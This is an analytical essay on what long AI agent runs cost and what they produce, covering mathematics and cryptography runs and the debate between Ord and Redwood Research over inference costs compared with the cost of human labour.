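The model's first attempts at AES produced nothing, and it concluded that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. The run became productive after the researcher repeatedly told the model to look for new ideas and not to switch to an easier target. If the researcher had stopped after the first attempts, the money would have bought nothing, and the failure would probably have gone unpublished.

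### Mathematics

In August 2026 Anthropic described a long run that missed its goal. A staff member who was not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. In the first session the model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half directing about 60 sub-agents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work.

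The run did not prove the hypothesis that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, but it produced a lesser result. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros do, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Two Anthropic mathematicians studied the argument, and Claude helped write a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. Anthropic gave no price, but at the AES run's rate of about $100 per million output tokens, with everything included, they would have cost roughly $3,000.

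A month later, OpenAI used agents on a different scale. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI heard rumors on 1 September that two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous math problems with a $1 million prize each, had been solved. It set groups of agents, running a new internal model, to work on all the Millennium Prize problems still open and on a few others.

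The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI asked some groups of agents to prove that this never happens and others to prove that it can. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents there from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also shared each group's most useful ideas with the others and switched the agents to an improved version of the model partway through.

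Eighty-eight hours after the first agents started, the winning group of about 10,000 agents proved that the equations can break down under a smooth outside force. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof by far the most important an AI model had produced. If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, the total was 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as one person would work full-time in about 440 years. The true figure is probably lower, since many agents joined late.

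The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. These calculations leave out the cost of everything the agents read, but OpenAI also pays less for computing than its list price.

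In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the example Brown had used in 2024. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released the proof in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

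We can't tell whether it was also a very long run in Brown's sense. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account, in which he guided Claude to the right setting and Claude then went far ahead. The account covers about six weeks, from a related OpenAI announcement to the finished proof. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that computing was central to the result, but notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much was used.

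The table lists the runs on a single problem for which the developers published the length and either the token count or the price.

| Run | Time and agents | Tokens | Price | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design tool (OpenAI) | 25 hours, one session | 13 million | Unpublished | Automatic tests at each milestone |
| C compiler (Anthropic) | 2 weeks, 16 agents | 2 billion read, 140 million written | Just under $20,000 | Test suites, comparison with GCC |
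| Attack on HAWK (Anthropic) | 60 hours, several agents | Unpublished | About $100,000 | Running the attack |
| Attack on weakened AES (Anthropic) | About a week | 1 billion written | About $100,000 | Two researchers for nearly a month |
| Zeros on the Riemann line (Anthropic) | Two sessions, the second a day and a half with about 60 sub-agents | 31 million written | Unpublished | Lean, two mathematicians |
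| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | 88 hours, about 10,000 agents | 130 billion written | "Millions of dollars" | Lean |

Hourly cost is a poor guide to which of these runs was worthwhile, as we would expect from the threshold argument. The compiler cost about $60 per hour of clock time, HAWK about $1,700, and Navier–Stokes about $74,000, using the $6.5 million estimate. The compiler was the cheapest by the hour, but it has an excellent free substitute, whereas no one had previously solved the other two problems.

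### Failed runs and typical returns

These runs leave little doubt that a large budget can sometimes buy a result that experts had failed to reach in years of trying. It is much harder to work out how often this happens, because developers rarely announce runs that cost $100,000 and find nothing. Suppose a company tries 20 problems at $100,000 each, solves one and publishes only that solution. The reported cost would be $100,000, but the company would have spent $2 million to get one success.

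OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes is unusually helpful because it includes the total number of output tokens used on all the problems. The successful effort used 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens, which would cost $6.5 million at list prices. If we count all the tokens toward the one Millennium problem that the agents solved, the cost rises to $15 million, about 2.3 times as much. Apart from the Euler result, OpenAI reports no solution from the other 170 billion tokens. But we can't call this one success in six attempts, because OpenAI moved agents off the other problems early.

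OpenAI also started with a hint that few buyers will get. It had heard that someone had solved two of these problems, and a problem that somebody has just solved is much more likely to be solvable than one that nobody has. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the unpublished work behind the rumors. Willison suggests that in future, a rumor of a solution may be enough to make others spend millions of dollars trying to get there first.

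The rumors concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had been working on related problems for almost a year with the help of Claude and Codex. Scientific American reports that their progress was slow until 15 August, when they proved that the Euler equations can break down. In November they released a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. Two experts guiding AI models had therefore solved similar problems without, as far as anyone has said, using 10,000 agents. Their computing bill is unknown. OpenAI's run clearly saved time, but we can't rule out that a cheaper approach would have worked.

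A direct test of the threshold would give the same model the same problem at several budgets, and none of these developers reports running one. Anthropic's August attempt comes closest. Its first session produced nothing, and the longer second session, which used 60 sub-agents, produced a new theorem. But the second session happened only once, and the user also gave the model fresh encouragement. In the compiler project and the unit distance problem, a better model made the difference.

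We also don't know how much the results were worth in money. In every case with a published price or estimate, the company that developed the model also paid for the run. OpenAI and Anthropic gain from such results in ways a customer would not, because they learn what their models can do and attract people who may buy more tokens. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was curious whether its model could solve the Navier–Stokes problem too. OpenAI does not intend to claim the $1 million prize, which would not have covered the cost.

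Most of the successes also come from mathematics and software, where a machine can check the result cheaply. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) counts dozens of open mathematical problems solved in recent months by AI or with heavy AI help. Of the three prizes Brown named in 2024, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the only one a computer could check by itself. A new drug or battery needs laboratory work after the run, and a drug also needs trials in patients. If a model proposes 100 drugs and one of them works, finding out which one may cost far more than the run.

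A company considering a $100,000 run on its own problem can therefore be fairly sure that such runs sometimes succeed, but it has little basis for estimating the odds.

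## The case that costs will outrun usefulness

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, agrees that longer runs can produce better results but doubts that buyers will find them affordable. In a series of essays that began in January 2025, he argues that AI companies now depend on a kind of progress that raises the price of every task. If that price rises faster than the amount of human work the AI replaces, few people will want to pay for the new abilities.

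### Paying once and paying every time

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, starts from the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. If a company spends $1 billion training a model that does 10 billion tasks, training adds 10 cents to the cost of each task. If the company spends ten times as much on training and the better model attracts ten times as many tasks, training still adds 10 cents. But if the company gets the same improvement by having the model write ten times as many tokens per task, each task costs ten times as much to run, however many customers there are.

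The contrast is less sharp in practice, because heavier training usually goes with a larger model, which costs more to run on every task, easy or hard. With longer runs, a user can spend 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem and nothing extra on a simple one, which is how supporters of very long runs want people to use them.

Ord points out that if each task needs 100 times as much inference compute, a developer's chips can do only 1% as many. He also thinks the first systems to match people at a job might cost more than those people for a while, which would give policymakers and safety researchers time to study the systems before they spread. As each use becomes more expensive, access would also become less equal. Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the era when everyone had the same AI was over, since OpenAI was introducing a tier at ten times the price.

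The research firm Gartner also forecasts that the inference cost of each agentic workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028, even though models are getting cheaper (Davison, 2026, *AI inference costs set to soar*). That alone wouldn't make agents worse value, because a workflow in 2028 may also do more.

Developers have a way to turn the cost of long runs back into a one-off cost. They can let a model solve problems slowly, train a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeat. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. By the end, it played at a professional's level, with a rating of 3,055, even without searching ahead through possible moves. With search, its rating was 5,185. In October 2025, Ord thought this method might also work for language models, at least in mathematics and programming, but had not seen any company succeed with it.

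### Why a straight line can mean poor returns

When OpenAI launched o1 in 2024, it published a chart of the model's score on the AIME, a difficult mathematics test, at different amounts of inference compute. The points rose in a nearly straight line, but the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplied the compute by ten. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord calls this a log-x chart and explains why it makes the model's progress look better than it is.

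On OpenAI's chart, 100 times as much compute took the score from about 20% to about 80%. Between those points the line is roughly

score = 20 + 30 × log₁₀(C / C₀)

where C is the compute used and C₀ is the amount that gives a score of 20%. If that amount costs $1 a question, a score of 50% costs $10 and a score of 80% costs $100. The first 30 points cost an extra $9 and the next 30 an extra $90. On an ordinary axis the same line would climb steeply and then almost flatten out.

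Costs that multiply like this are typical of brute force, or trying the same simple thing over and over. Ord compared OpenAI's chart with results from the 2024 paper *Large Language Monkeys*, in which researchers ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Those models' scores also rose in a nearly straight line between 20% and 80%. OpenAI's chart therefore doesn't show whether o1's reasoning is any better than brute force, although Ord guesses that it is. A steeper line or a higher ceiling would be better evidence. In METR's tests on machine-learning research, for example, human experts gained more from extra time than the models did.

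The straight line shows average scores over many problems, so it fits both gradual improvement on each problem and a sharp threshold for each. If each problem's chance of success rises gradually with budget, the line counts against the threshold argument for long runs. Suppose a $1 run succeeds 20% of the time, a $100 run succeeds 80% of the time, and checking is free. A buyer who repeats the $1 run then pays $5 per success on average, while the $100 run costs $125 per success. But the average would also rise smoothly if each problem had its own sharp threshold and the thresholds were spread over a wide range of budgets. In that case, repeating the $1 run would never solve a problem that needs $50.

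Ord's most striking example was o3, which cost about $3,000 for each ARC-AGI puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. Ord estimated that better algorithms and cheaper hardware were cutting the cost of a given result about fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap would take five years to close, so o3's score showed what AI might do at a human price around 2030. In April, Ord (2025) reported that the estimated cost of o3's low setting had risen from $20 to $200 a puzzle, which would put the high setting at about $30,000.

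The forecast of five years now looks too long. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, the cost would fall a thousandfold in 2.7 years and ten-thousandfold in 3.6 years.

### How much of the gain came from longer reasoning

Developers turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. The model may learn to give better answers of the same length, at no extra cost to the user. It may also learn to make good use of much longer reasoning, in which case the user pays for the extra tokens every time.

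In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord separated the effect of training from that of longer reasoning. The paper compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a late-2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which Ord assumed was its starting point. Ord drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different lengths of reasoning, then measured how far below that line Sonnet 3.5 scored at its own, much shorter length. That gap is the gain from training alone. The rest of the improvement, up to Sonnet 3.7's best score, comes from longer reasoning.

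| Test | Gain from training at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |
| MATH level 5 (mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |

On MATH level 5, the newer model reasoned for up to 30 times as long, so its best score cost about 30 times as much per question. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had earlier estimated the split at about half and half by testing the newer model with its reasoning switched off. Ord pointed out that even with reasoning off, the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one.

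This comparison covers a single pair of models, both long superseded. The 45-point gain also depended on training, since the older model had not learned to reason at such length. Ord's split therefore shows what a user has to pay for, but the older model might not have gained 45 points just by running for longer.

Ord next asked, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, whether developers could avoid the extra cost per use by doing more reinforcement learning instead. OpenAI had published a second chart with o1, showing the model's score against the compute used for this training. A hundredfold increase took the score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope of the inference chart. At half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases, so an improvement that needs 100 times the inference compute would need about 10,000 times the training compute.

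Later models fitted the pattern. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens, roughly a reduction by the square root of ten (about 3.2).

These poor returns hardly mattered while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost of training. Most of the money went to pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raised the total cost of training by less than 10%. Once a developer spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI appeared to have reached that point with its Grok 4 model in July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one or two more cheap increases, after which most gains from extra computing would have to come from longer runs.

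### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, and that users pay for those outputs every time. It mainly doubts the figure of 10,000, because Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axis numbers OpenAI had removed. Ord found another version of the charts with relative numbers, which confirmed the hundredfold range but added no data points.

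The slope also depends on the training method. Epoch AI cites a study in which one reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much as another from the same increase in compute, though on a much smaller scale than o1. Doubling the slope on Ord's chart would make training about as productive as inference, and the square root would disappear. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it trained o1 and o3, because it cost so little then, and companies have probably improved their methods since.

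Epoch AI adds that the cost burden on users may not last. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, but the total cost was about a third as much. Epoch AI estimated that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold each year, but warned that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

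Falling prices help a buyer who can wait, but each new ability may still cost more when it first appears than the one before it did. Two months earlier, Ord had tried to measure whether this was the case.

### The hourly cost of an agent

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord proposed comparing agents with people by their hourly cost:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon / length of that horizon in human hours

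If a model with a two-hour horizon costs $20 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, even if it finishes in five minutes. The hourly cost stays the same if horizons and costs both triple in a year, and rises only when costs grow faster than horizons.

Ord first asked METR what its tests had cost, but the totals were of little use because METR lets a model keep spending until its success rate stops rising, and sometimes far beyond. METR (2026) has since described its headline horizons as roughly what a model achieves at the highest reasonable level of spending, and noted that this figure is not well defined if performance never levels off. That problem may grow, since Brown observed that GPT-5.5 can work for weeks before some of its scores stop rising.

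METR had, however, published a chart of the horizon that several models reached at each level of spending, with logarithmic scales on both axes. Ord added diagonal lines of constant hourly cost, along which a task twice as long costs twice as much. For each model, he then found the lowest-cost line that touched its curve.

Ord calls the point of contact the sweet spot, where the model's hourly cost is lowest. Up to that point, doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon. The horizon then grows more slowly than the spending, until the curve is almost flat. Ord sets the saturation point where a 10% increase in cost adds only 1% to the horizon, and admits that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If the curve kept that slope, doubling the horizon would take about 1,000 times the budget.

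The table gives Ord's hourly costs. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are now history.

| Worker | Lowest hourly cost given | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13, where its final plateau begins |
| GPT-5 | $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350, at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |

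Claude Sonnet 3.5 cost only 40 cents an hour at its cheapest task length, but costs rose steeply as models neared the limit of what they could do. For GPT-5, a 45-minute task cost about $10 and a two-hour task $240, about 24 times as much for less than three times the length. On tasks long enough that o3 failed half the time, it cost about $525 an attempt, compared with $180 for a person. Each success therefore cost about $1,050, not including the cost of checking the work.

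Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that part of METR's trend came from spending that could not keep growing. He suggested that the headline horizons might be becoming "the Formula 1 of AI performance", showing what is possible regardless of cost.

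### Doubts about the hourly figures

In the essay, Ord listed several weaknesses in the analysis. The chart covered few models, and METR had estimated the costs of the newer OpenAI models from the price of o1, which may have made them look several times too expensive. Some models gave no answer until they had almost used up their budget, so their curves jump at the end and it is hard to see where a plateau begins. Ord did not plot hourly cost against release date or calculate the strength of the correlation, and hoped METR would do so. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars and includes more models, showed the same general pattern, with a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest.

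By February 2026 Ord was more cautious, describing the METR data as "weak evidence of a noisy trend" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026).

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a further problem with the curves that same month, in the discussion of Greenblatt (2026), *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. The curves show what happens when a tester cuts an agent off early. An agent told it has $100 may spend the first $10 on preparation and have no results by then, whereas one told it has only $10 would work differently. Ord agreed that the curves do not show the best possible result at each budget. This matters most for small budgets, so the true sweet spots may be cheaper than Ord's. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable* goes further, arguing that the method overstates hourly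 costs many times over.

Ord's measure also assumes that a task's value grows in proportion to the time a person needs for it. In the February discussion, the commenter Ben West called this an implausible simplification. A finished two-week project may be worth far more than two one-week halves, so a buyer might accept a higher hourly cost. West pointed to OpenAI's figures, in which computing and revenue had both roughly tripled each year. Ord replied that revenue probably determined how much computing OpenAI could afford, not the other way round. The case against expensive runs depends heavily on how the value of AI work changes with its length, but neither Ord nor West had data on this.

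### A growing delay

Ord's forecast is that practical use of agents will lag further and further behind METR's headline trend. A new ability would first appear at an impractical price, and buyers would have to wait for the price to come down. If prices fall at a steady rate, we can write the wait as

years of delay = log(cost at first / human cost) / log(yearly fall in cost)

where a tenfold yearly fall counts as 10. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the longest tasks AI can do now cost the same as human labor, and that each year's new longest tasks start out twice as expensive relative to a person as the year before's. After three years they would start at eight times the human cost. With prices falling tenfold a year, the wait would be about 11 months. With prices falling fourfold, Ord's original estimate, it would be 18 months.

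Under these assumptions the delay keeps growing, as Ord predicts, but slowly enough that a company planning several years ahead might barely notice. The delay would matter much more if the cost of new abilities rose sharply or prices stopped falling. A buyer who needs the newest ability immediately would pay the full premium in any case.

Ord does not expect AI progress to stop. In the February discussion, he guessed that the boost from adding computing power, which had driven much of the progress since 2020, would become about half as important, and that any appreciable slowdown would come in 2027 or later. In *Broad Timelines*, another 2026 essay, he gives 2038 as the median date for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away.

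METR's horizons have kept growing quickly through 2026, but Ord had said this might happen, partly because testers and developers would spend more on each run. The problem he describes would not show up on a chart that ignores cost. A fair test would be to track the length of task that agents can finish for less than a person would charge, and check whether it grows more slowly than the headline horizon.

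## The case that long runs are already cheap beside human labour

In a March 2026 test, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, found that current models complete tasks near the limit of their ability for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. If that is right, bills are rising because models are doing bigger jobs, and bills could rise a long way before people became cheaper.

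### Bigger tasks and worse value

The test grew out of Greenblatt's February post, which Redwood also published. Greenblatt points out that a run can become more expensive because the task would also have taken a person longer, or because the compute costs more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second brings AI labor closer to being uneconomic.

Suppose a model does a one-hour task for $4, while a specialist charges $120. Its successor does an eight-hour task for $32, while the specialist charges $960. The model's cost has grown eightfold but is still about 3% of the specialist's, so developers could keep extending task length this way without pricing out their customers. If the successor had cost $32 for a two-hour task, for which the specialist charges $240, that share would have risen to 13%. Developers could not keep extending task length at that rate, because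 a share of 3% can double only about five times before the model costs as much as the specialist.

Greenblatt used invented data to sketch how a model's time horizon might depend on its budget. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the human line is straight by definition, because a person paid for twice as long can do a task twice as long. Greenblatt expects a model's line to start roughly parallel to the human one, at a constant fraction of human cost, and then to flatten as tasks become too hard for the model.

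More spending can still help on the flatter part of the curve, especially when results are easy to check. In one of Greenblatt's examples, eight times the compute doubles the horizon, which multiplies the ratio of AI cost to human cost by four. A model that starts at 3% of human cost could double its horizon twice and still cost only 48% as much as a human. A third doubling would raise its cost to almost twice the human cost.

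In this sketch, a more capable model is slightly cheaper and stays on the straight part of the line for longer tasks, so it can do them at the same low ratio of AI cost to human cost. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this kind. The gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad were a likely exception, because they probably relied on spending much more relative to human cost.

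Ord replied the same day, saying that METR's curves start even better than Greenblatt had assumed. For some models, the horizon seemed to grow as the fifth power of compute or faster, so doubling the budget would make the horizon more than 30 times as long. But the curves for OpenAI's models crossed, with o1 doing better than the newer o3 and GPT-5 at small budgets, which doesn't fit the sketch. The straight part may also be shorter in ordinary work than in tests, because much of the effort in ordinary work goes into finding out what the task is.

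### Cost ratios in METR's data

A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than horizons do. Redwood's analysis is a more detailed version of that check. For each run in METR's public data, Redwood multiplied the number of tokens by the average of the model's input and output prices, then divided the result by the human cost of the task.

Redwood estimated what models cost near the limit of their ability by looking at completed tasks that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as each model's 50% horizon. For a model with a two-hour horizon, these are tasks of about 95 minutes to 2 hours 35 minutes. As horizons grew from minutes to hours, the median cost ratio for these tasks stayed far below 1 and did not trend upward. The same was true at the 80% horizon, although o1-preview and o1 were noticeably more expensive there.

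Among the tasks that a model completed, the longer ones had lower cost ratios. Redwood does not conclude that models are more efficient at long tasks, because models complete few long tasks, and those are probably the ones that happen to be cheap. But only successes raise a model's measured horizon, so if high spending on long tasks had driven METR's trend, the successes on those tasks would have had high cost ratios.

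### The affordable horizon

Redwood then asked how fast horizons would have grown if buyers had refused to pay more than a set fraction of the human cost. It defined the affordable horizon as the longest task that a model has at least a 50% chance of completing within that limit. If the limit is 1/32 and a human specialist charges $120 an hour, a run on a two-hour task could cost at most $7.50.

The chance of an affordable success is the product of two others:

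chance of an affordable success = chance of success × chance that a successful run is within the limit

As tasks get longer, runs are less likely to succeed, but successful runs are more likely to stay within the limit. A single logistic curve can't capture both trends, because it either rises or falls throughout. Redwood therefore fitted a separate curve to each probability and multiplied the two.

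Suppose a model completes 70% of one-hour tasks, and 80% of those successes stay within the cost limit. Its chance of an affordable success is 56%. If it completes 50% of two-hour tasks, and 90% of those successes stay within the limit, the chance is 45%. Its ordinary horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is two hours. Its affordable horizon, which counts only successes within the limit, is between one and two hours.

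Tighter spending limits only modestly shortened the horizon of Claude 4 Opus, the model Redwood used as an illustration. They also made little difference to the pace of progress. Across models, the horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, or grew twelve- to sixteenfold a year, whether spending was unlimited or capped at a quarter, an eighth or 1/32 of human cost. The 80% horizon doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months. The strictest limits excluded some models, so the trends under those limits rest on fewer data points.

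These results count against Ord's forecast that affordable uses will fall ever further behind METR's trend. Even if growth under the strictest limit were the slowest in that range, a buyer who kept to that limit would fall only about five weeks further behind each year.

### Why Ord's hourly costs were so much higher

Ord estimated that GPT-5 and o3 cost about as much per hour as a person, or more. Redwood argues that Ord's method does not give the real hourly cost of any set of tasks. For the chart that Ord used, METR gave every task the same maximum budget, regardless of length, and counted unfinished runs as failures. METR then fits the 50% horizon to results on all the tasks, so a success on a four-hour task can raise a horizon that is still under two hours. The budget has to be large enough for the four-hour task, but Ord's method divides it by the shorter horizon.

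Suppose a model always costs $3 per hour of human work. A four-hour task then costs $12, so METR can record a success on it only with a budget of at least $12. If the model's horizon at that budget is 1.6 hours, dividing the budget by the horizon gives $7.50 per hour, two and a half times the true cost.

Redwood's real example is GPT-5, whose successful runs on tasks that take people one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. But it needed a budget above $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. As the budget rose beyond $10, most of the growth in its horizon came from tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours.

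Redwood estimated that Ord's method overstates the median hourly cost by 9 to 64 times, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much, it could create a false trend or hide a real one. Comparing with the median is somewhat harsh on the method, because a budget has to cover expensive runs, which have little effect on the median. However, Redwood found that the mean was also much lower than the method implied.

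Old price estimates probably explain part of the disagreement too. Ord's figures of $120 an hour for GPT-5 and $350 for o3 relied on estimates that METR based on the price of o1. Redwood applied its own version of the method to its data and got between $5 and $59 an hour.

Ord's figures are still useful to someone who must set one spending limit for a mixed batch of tasks and wants the model to reach its full time horizon. But most runs will cost much less than the limit, and a buyer who knows roughly how long a task takes a person can set a lower limit.

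Ord commented on a draft of Redwood's analysis but does not seem to have published a reply. Before the analysis came out, Ord had written in a forum comment that the available METR data were enough to raise the question but not really to answer it.

### How reliable is the 3% figure?

The 3% figure covers only successful runs, which may be cheaper than failed ones. When Redwood included failures, the median ratios rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but barely changed for most other models. Failures would have to be very expensive to overturn the result. At a 50% success rate, the cost per success is 6% of the human cost if a failure costs the same as a success, and 33% if it costs ten times as much.

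The cost of checking, which Redwood left out, makes a bigger difference. In the earlier example of a $960 task with a 50% success rate and a $200 check, a run at 3% of the human cost would bring the cost per success to $458. The agent would still be cheaper than the human, but at 48% of the cost instead of 3%.

Redwood's token prices are approximate. METR's data give only the total number of tokens in each run, so Redwood assumed that half were input and half output. Agents use mostly input tokens, which are cheaper, so this assumption may overstate their costs. Redwood also took prices from OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, which listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice Anthropic's own price. METR had recorded exact costs for a few tasks, and Redwood found its estimates reasonably close to them.

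The human side of the ratio is also uncertain. METR suspects that its human times are too long, and if an employee needed only half as long, the ratio would rise from 3% to 6%. In January 2026, one of the main researchers behind METR's original horizon paper warned that many people overstate how precise the horizons are.

METR's models did not all use the same harness, and Redwood could not correct for this. Redwood argues that harness differences would noticeably affect the trend only if they changed costs many times over. Liu and Han found a three- to fourfold gap between harnesses for one model. A gap of that size could hide a moderate rise in the ratio of AI cost to human cost, but it is unlikely to turn 3% into 100%.

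The ratio also leaves out the time a user spends waiting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) priced that time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. On a set of programming tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol always solved, including it raised the model's average cost at the highest effort setting from $1.24 to $4.62. The increase corresponds to about six minutes of waiting. Few people watch a run that takes days, so the cost of waiting matters mainly for short runs.

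Agents are also far cheaper than people in other comparisons. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while agents cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. If checking were free, the more expensive agent would need to succeed only about one time in ten to cost less per completed task than a person. But these were small jobs, and the models are now old.

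In September 2025, METR's David Rein said on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, that METR was capping runs at about 8 million tokens. Even on METR's longer tasks, a run within that cap was at least ten times cheaper than paying an expert. But Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive as models got better at using inference compute.

### Tasks that take people weeks

Redwood's analysis covers few tasks long enough to show whether runs of several days are cheap. It used METR's older task suite and came out eight months before METR presented its results on week-long tasks. Later work has a similar gap. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to tasks that would take a person a year, but it leaves out models with time horizons above 16 hours.

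*AgentTime* (2026) tested whether agents can control how long they run. At list prices, 666 runs cost about $3,000 with OpenAI's Sol ($4.50 per run), $9,000 with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ($13.50 per run) and $12,000 with OpenAI's Astra ($18 per run). We don't know what a person would have charged for the same work, so we can't calculate the ratio of AI cost to human cost.

Whether the ratio of AI cost to human pay stays low on longer tasks depends partly on the harness. If the harness keeps the whole record, the cost of reading it grows with the square of the number of steps, while a human's pay grows in proportion to the time worked. The ratio therefore doubles when the task doubles in length, so a model at 3% on two-hour tasks would reach 60% on 40-hour tasks. Compaction can keep the ratio roughly constant, provided that losing the dropped information doesn't cause too many failures.

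Anthropic's C compiler is one of the few very long runs with both a published price and a rough estimate of the human time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an April 2026 post about software engineering, lists it among demonstrations of work that would take people months to years. At $120 an hour, the compiler's $20,000 would pay a specialist for about a month. The agents therefore cost about a third as much as a person who needed three months, or 8% as much as one who needed a year. They were probably cheaper than a person, though by a smaller margin than at Redwood's ratio of 3%. These ratios leave out the time Carlini spent on the tests.

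The same post tentatively estimates that, by March 2026, models had a 50% horizon of at least a month on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Much of the work that companies pay for is harder to check or needs more new ideas.

Steinberger's experiment is a less encouraging comparison. The $1.3 million spent on 100 agents would have paid for about 65 specialists for the month. Without paying extra for faster replies, the agents would have cost as much as about 15. No one has published a measure of how much human work the agents replaced, so we can't tell whether they were cheaper than people.

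Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. A buyer can therefore solve many problems cheaply, but soon reaches a point where more spending achieves little. This means very long runs may not be worth buying, even if agents are cheap on everything they can do.

Cunningham, who works at METR, explains what this means for a company's budget. A company should keep spending on agents until the last dollar brings in just one dollar of value. At that point,

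spending / value = elasticity

where the elasticity is the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. If 1% more spending adds 0.5% more value, the company spends $1 for every $2 of value. If it adds only 0.1%, the company spends $1 for every $10. So agents can be excellent value precisely because large budgets add so little, in which case a low cost ratio is no reason to expect more from a longer run.

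### What would settle the dispute

Ord measures how much a buyer must be willing to spend to reach a model's full horizon, while Redwood measures what successful runs actually cost. A model that does most tasks cheaply but needs a huge budget for the hardest few will therefore look cheap by Redwood's measure and expensive by Ord's.

As Epoch AI points out, Ord's analysis also includes only models that were the best available at release, so it can't show how quickly an existing ability gets cheaper. METR (2026) treats that as a separate measurement, in which the tester fixes a score and compares what different agents spend to reach it.

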